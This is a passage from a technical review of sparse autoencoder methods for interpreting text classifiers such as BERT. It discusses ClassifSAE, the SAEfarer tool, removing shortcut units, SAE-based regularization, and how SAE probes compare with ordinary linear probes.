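Le Bail and colleagues designed ClassifSAE, an SAE specifically for classifiers. For BERT, they train it on the CLS vector from the last layer, so each text supplies one vector. The SAE has twice as many units as the vector has coordinates and keeps ten active. At the same time, they train a linear classifier to predict BERT's label from a small group of the units. This concentrates the information that determines the label in that group, while the other units help with reconstruction.

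A further penalty discourages units from activating on more than 10% of the texts. In a batch of 500 texts, a unit can activate on 50 without a penalty, and any activation on additional texts adds to the loss. Le Bail and colleagues added this penalty because some units activated on a very large share of the data and were strongly correlated with each other.

The experiments compared ClassifSAE with four other methods on seven language models and four datasets, covering news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. Each method was set to find 20 concepts. The table gives the BERT results, averaged over the datasets.

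| Method | Labels kept after reconstruction (%) | Labels changed by removing one concept (%) | Similarity of activating texts | Texts that activate a concept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 99.5 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 100 |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5 | 6.6 | 0.25 | 37.6 |
| HI-Concept | 99.3 | 29.7 | 0.18 | 39.2 |
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 97.4 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 20.4 |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7 | 9.9 | 0.45 | 9.5 |

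The third column counts only texts that activate the concept, because an average over all texts would understate the effect of rare concepts. If a concept is active in 2% of the texts and removing it changes the label of half of those texts, the average over all texts is 1%.

Removing a unit from the ordinary SAE rarely changes a label, so its units seem to be about as redundant as BERT's coordinates. Removing ClassifSAE's units has more effect, and removing HI-Concept's has three times the effect of ClassifSAE's. This is partly because HI-Concept's training directly rewards concepts whose removal changes the prediction. ClassifSAE trains faster, taking about two and a half minutes for BERT on news topics, compared with 11 minutes for HI-Concept.

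ClassifSAE's advantage in interpretability depends on the similarity score in the fourth column. Le Bail and colleagues use a separate sentence encoder to convert the texts that activate a concept into vectors, then measure how similar the vectors are. This works well for topics, since articles about hacking resemble each other. The score could underrate a unit that responds to negated criticism, because "the food isn't bad" and "never a boring scene" share a construction but not a topic.

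Half of the IMDB reviews are positive, so a single unit for "positive" would exceed the 10% limit. The limit therefore strongly pushes the SAE to divide positive reviews among at least five units, and the method will produce finer categories whether or not BERT itself distinguishes them.

Like the sparse decision layer of Wong and colleagues, ClassifSAE is a new model fitted to BERT's vectors. Le Bail and colleagues train it with a loss weight of 1 on label prediction and 0.01 on reconstruction, so its units could reflect what helps predict BERT's labels more than BERT's own structure. The removal test partly guards against this because it passes the altered vector through BERT's original decision layer.

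### Ranking units by the model's predictions and errors

A large SAE has too many units for anyone to read through. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) introduces SAEfarer, a tool that helps users choose which ones to inspect. For each unit, it collects the texts in which at least one token activates the unit and counts their true and predicted labels in a confusion matrix. The user picks a combination of labels, such as "predicted business, actually science", and the tool ranks the units by the share of their texts with that combination.

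Kerrigan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study a BERT model that sorts news articles into four topics. The autoencoder has 6,144 units, of which eight can be active on each token. Some units had an obvious meaning, such as mentions of Nintendo consoles, discussion of hostages, or the first number in a sports score. One unit was associated with science articles that the model wrongly classified as business.

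The same ranking could reveal opposite-sentiment features in a film review classifier. Here are invented counts for three units, each active in 200 reviews.

| Words that activate the unit | Classed as positive | Wrongly classed as positive |
|---|---|---|
| "horrible", "brutal" (in plot summaries) | 175 (87.5%) | 35 (17.5%) |
| "bad", "boring" (when negated) | 185 (92.5%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| "awful", "dull" | 12 (6%) | 4 (2%) |

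Ranking by the share classed as positive puts the first two units near the top, where a user would notice that they fire on negative words. Ranking by the share wrongly classed as positive puts only the first unit near the top. The first unit is therefore the better candidate for a shortcut, while the second probably helps the model process negation.

But these are only associations, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge. An article of 50 tokens can activate up to 400 of the 6,144 units, and the tool counts the article's label for all of them. The grim-plot unit might have no effect and just fire alongside another unit that causes the errors. Rare units can also get misleadingly high scores. A unit that fires in only three reviews scores 100% if all three are classed as positive. The tool shows how often each unit fires, so users can allow for this.

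The ranking also treats weak activations like strong ones, although they often mean different things. One unit responded most strongly to text about the Space Shuttle, but it also responded more weakly to "shuttled" in a context unrelated to space. Another responded most strongly to nuclear weapons and more weakly to troops, threats and attacks in general.

Five doctoral students who work on interpretability each spent 30 minutes exploring the news model with the tool. They found the rankings helpful but had trouble understanding some units. A unit's activation depends on the whole article, but the tool showed only a few words around the strongest token, so the unit might respond differently when a user copied this snippet into the test box. One participant liked the tool but said it would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". Kerrigan and colleagues suggest trying other SAE sizes and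 sparsity levels and excluding the padding tokens that fill up short texts.

### Removing unwanted units

A stronger test of whether units are useful is to remove those that represent a shortcut and see whether the classifier improves. Karvonen and colleagues did this with a linear classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses using short professional biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The researchers then set as many as 50 units to zero. One way they chose these units was to take those with a large absolute Iⱼ and have a language model pick out the ones unrelated to the profession.

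They tested the altered classifier on biographies with equal numbers of each combination of gender and profession, and calculated

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before).

The best possible accuracy is that of a classifier trained directly on the profession. If the removal raised accuracy from 60% to 75%, and the best possible was 90%, the score would be 0.5.

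Karvonen and colleagues found that removing SAE units improved the biased classifier in both language models they tested. TopK and another recent SAE design worked better than the original one. The researchers say they wanted to compare SAEs with each other, not to beat other ways of removing a concept. Their results therefore show that SAEs can isolate gender to some extent, but not that SAEs are the best tool for it.

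In *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed how the classifier learns. They trained logistic regression on the activations of Mistral-7B, a generative model, for three tasks: detecting toxic messages, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and diagnosing a disease from a conversation with a doctor. They used a language model to label each SAE unit as relevant or irrelevant to the task, based on the texts that most activated the unit.

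Wu and colleagues subtracted the irrelevant units from the activations and added a penalty to the classifier's loss:

β × Σ |w · dⱼ|, summed over the irrelevant units.

Each term is the size of a unit's effective weight, so using any irrelevant unit adds to the classifier's penalty. The table gives averages over six training runs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Toxic messages (F1) | Preferred answers (accuracy) | Diagnosis (F1) |
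|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with early stopping | 41.0 | 69.0 | 63.2 |
| Best method without an SAE | 44.8 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| Units subtracted, no penalty | 40.8 | 67.5 | 64.1 |
| Units subtracted, with penalty | 50.4 | 72.4 | 68.2 |

The gain on toxic messages is substantial. On preferred answers, the method is only one point better than a general technique that doesn't need an SAE. The five-point gain on diagnosis is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was 6.1 points.

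Subtracting the units without applying the penalty had almost no effect, probably because other units point in similar directions. Suppose a classifier has w = (2, 0), an unwanted unit has the direction (1, 0), and a remaining unit has the direction (0.8, 0.6). Their effective weights, which are their dot products with w, are 2 and 1.6. Deleting the unwanted unit leaves the remaining unit's weight at 1.6, so the shortcut can still affect the score. The penalty reduces the first coordinate of w, which lowers both weights.

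This carries the same risk for negation as removing attention heads does. If a language model labeled a unit for "not" as irrelevant to sentiment, the penalty would also weaken any unit for "not bad" that has a similar direction.

### What a unit does and when it fires

Most descriptions of SAE units come from the texts that activate them, much as LIME's word clouds describe a coordinate by the words that increase its value. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that such descriptions leave out what changes in the model when the unit is active. They instead examine the unit's encoder weights, which determine what it responds to, and its decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstructed activation.

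In three generative models, researchers compared the sparse autoencoders' encoder weights with the vectors of input words, and their decoder directions with the vectors the models use to score the next word. They counted a unit as meaningful if its ten best-matching words were similar in spelling and in the model's own vectors, and the match was concentrated on a few words. About a quarter of the units in two Gemma models met these criteria when judged by their decoder directions.

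The most relevant result for opposite-sentiment features comes from Llama-3.1-8B, where many units in the early layers clearly recognised particular input words but almost none promoted a coherent set of output words. In the last layer, over half the units promoted such a set, but hardly any passed the test for input words. An accurate description of what activates a unit can therefore give little information about the unit's effect.

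Liu and Deng checked the decoder side by setting units to zero in prompts that activated them strongly. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, zeroing a unit that had passed their test changed the score of its best-matching word more than zeroing a comparable unit that had failed. Part of that difference is unsurprising, since they had selected the passing units for writing strongly towards a few words.

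The decoder side is much simpler for a classifier than for a generative model, which scores every word in its vocabulary. A two-class decision layer computes only one difference between scores, so a CLS unit's effective weight determines its direct effect.

### Do SAEs beat plain probes?

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. If an SAE separates the ideas in a vector, a probe that uses a few of the SAE's units should do well, especially with little or noisy data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 two-class datasets with Gemma-2-9B, a generative model, without fine-tuning it.

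For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE units whose average activation differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the model's activations. They chose the best method for each dataset on validation data, so that test results would not influence the choice, and did this once with the SAE probes included and once without. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

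With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The SAE probes had no advantage with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. Compared directly with logistic regression, they also did no better on average with wrong training labels or with test texts that differed from the training texts.

A unit's label can be broader than what the unit detects. For example, a unit described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUC was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A unit labelled "negated criticism" might likewise respond to "not bad" but not to "hardly a failure".

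SAEs helped Kantamneni and colleagues find a flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. A single SAE unit distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, yet it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could score well without using anything else about the writing. But the researchers then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most to punctuation, so this simpler method would have exposed the same flaw.

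In another dataset, where the task was to recognise ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On these sentences, a single SAE unit agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. Across all sentences, however, the two were about equally accurate when judged by the same vote, so the unit must have done worse on the other 75%.

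The evidence that SAEs help is narrower. Kantamneni and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by Bricken and colleagues that found SAE probes slightly better on one dataset, and a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues that found an advantage on safety-related datasets. Both used SAE activations from all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% when they used only the last token. The figure dropped to 8.7% after the ordinary probes were also given a good way to use all the tokens. The earlier advantage may have come partly from weak comparison methods, although SAE probes still did better on a few datasets.

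The case against using SAEs for prediction seems strong, but it matters less for inspecting a fine-tuned classifier, because the decision layer is already a good probe for the label. It is still unclear whether SAE units explain the classifier's scores better than coordinates do. A probe gives one direction for a property that the researcher has named in advance, while an SAE can split that direction into parts and may reveal a property that nobody thought to look for.

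Probes and sparse units can also be used together. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, then traced each probe's score back to sparse units. The units came from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reproduce an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation vector.

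In Gemma-2-2B, removing the units that mattered only for the toxicity probe lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's next word. Removing the units that mattered only for the next word changed that word every time but barely moved the probe's score, which was 101.8. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe's units also changed the next word in 25% of cases. These results show that a probe can detect a property that has little effect on the model's output. Tracing a fine-tuned classifier's decision score directly avoids this problem.

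For the SST model, this would mean training an SAE on the final CLS vector and using it to take the odd coordinate apart. Each coordinate is approximately a sum over units,

hᵢ ≈ z₁d₁ᵢ + z₂d₂ᵢ + … + constant,

where dⱼᵢ is the amount that unit j adds to coordinate i when its activation is 1. Multiplying a term by the decision weight wᵢ gives the part of the score that unit j contributes through that coordinate. If the largest terms came from units for negated criticism, the coordinate's positive weight would make sense. If they came from one unit for insults and several unrelated units for praise, the coordinate would be a mixture. Removing the insult unit's share from that coordinate alone would then show how much it raises the scores of hostile reviews.
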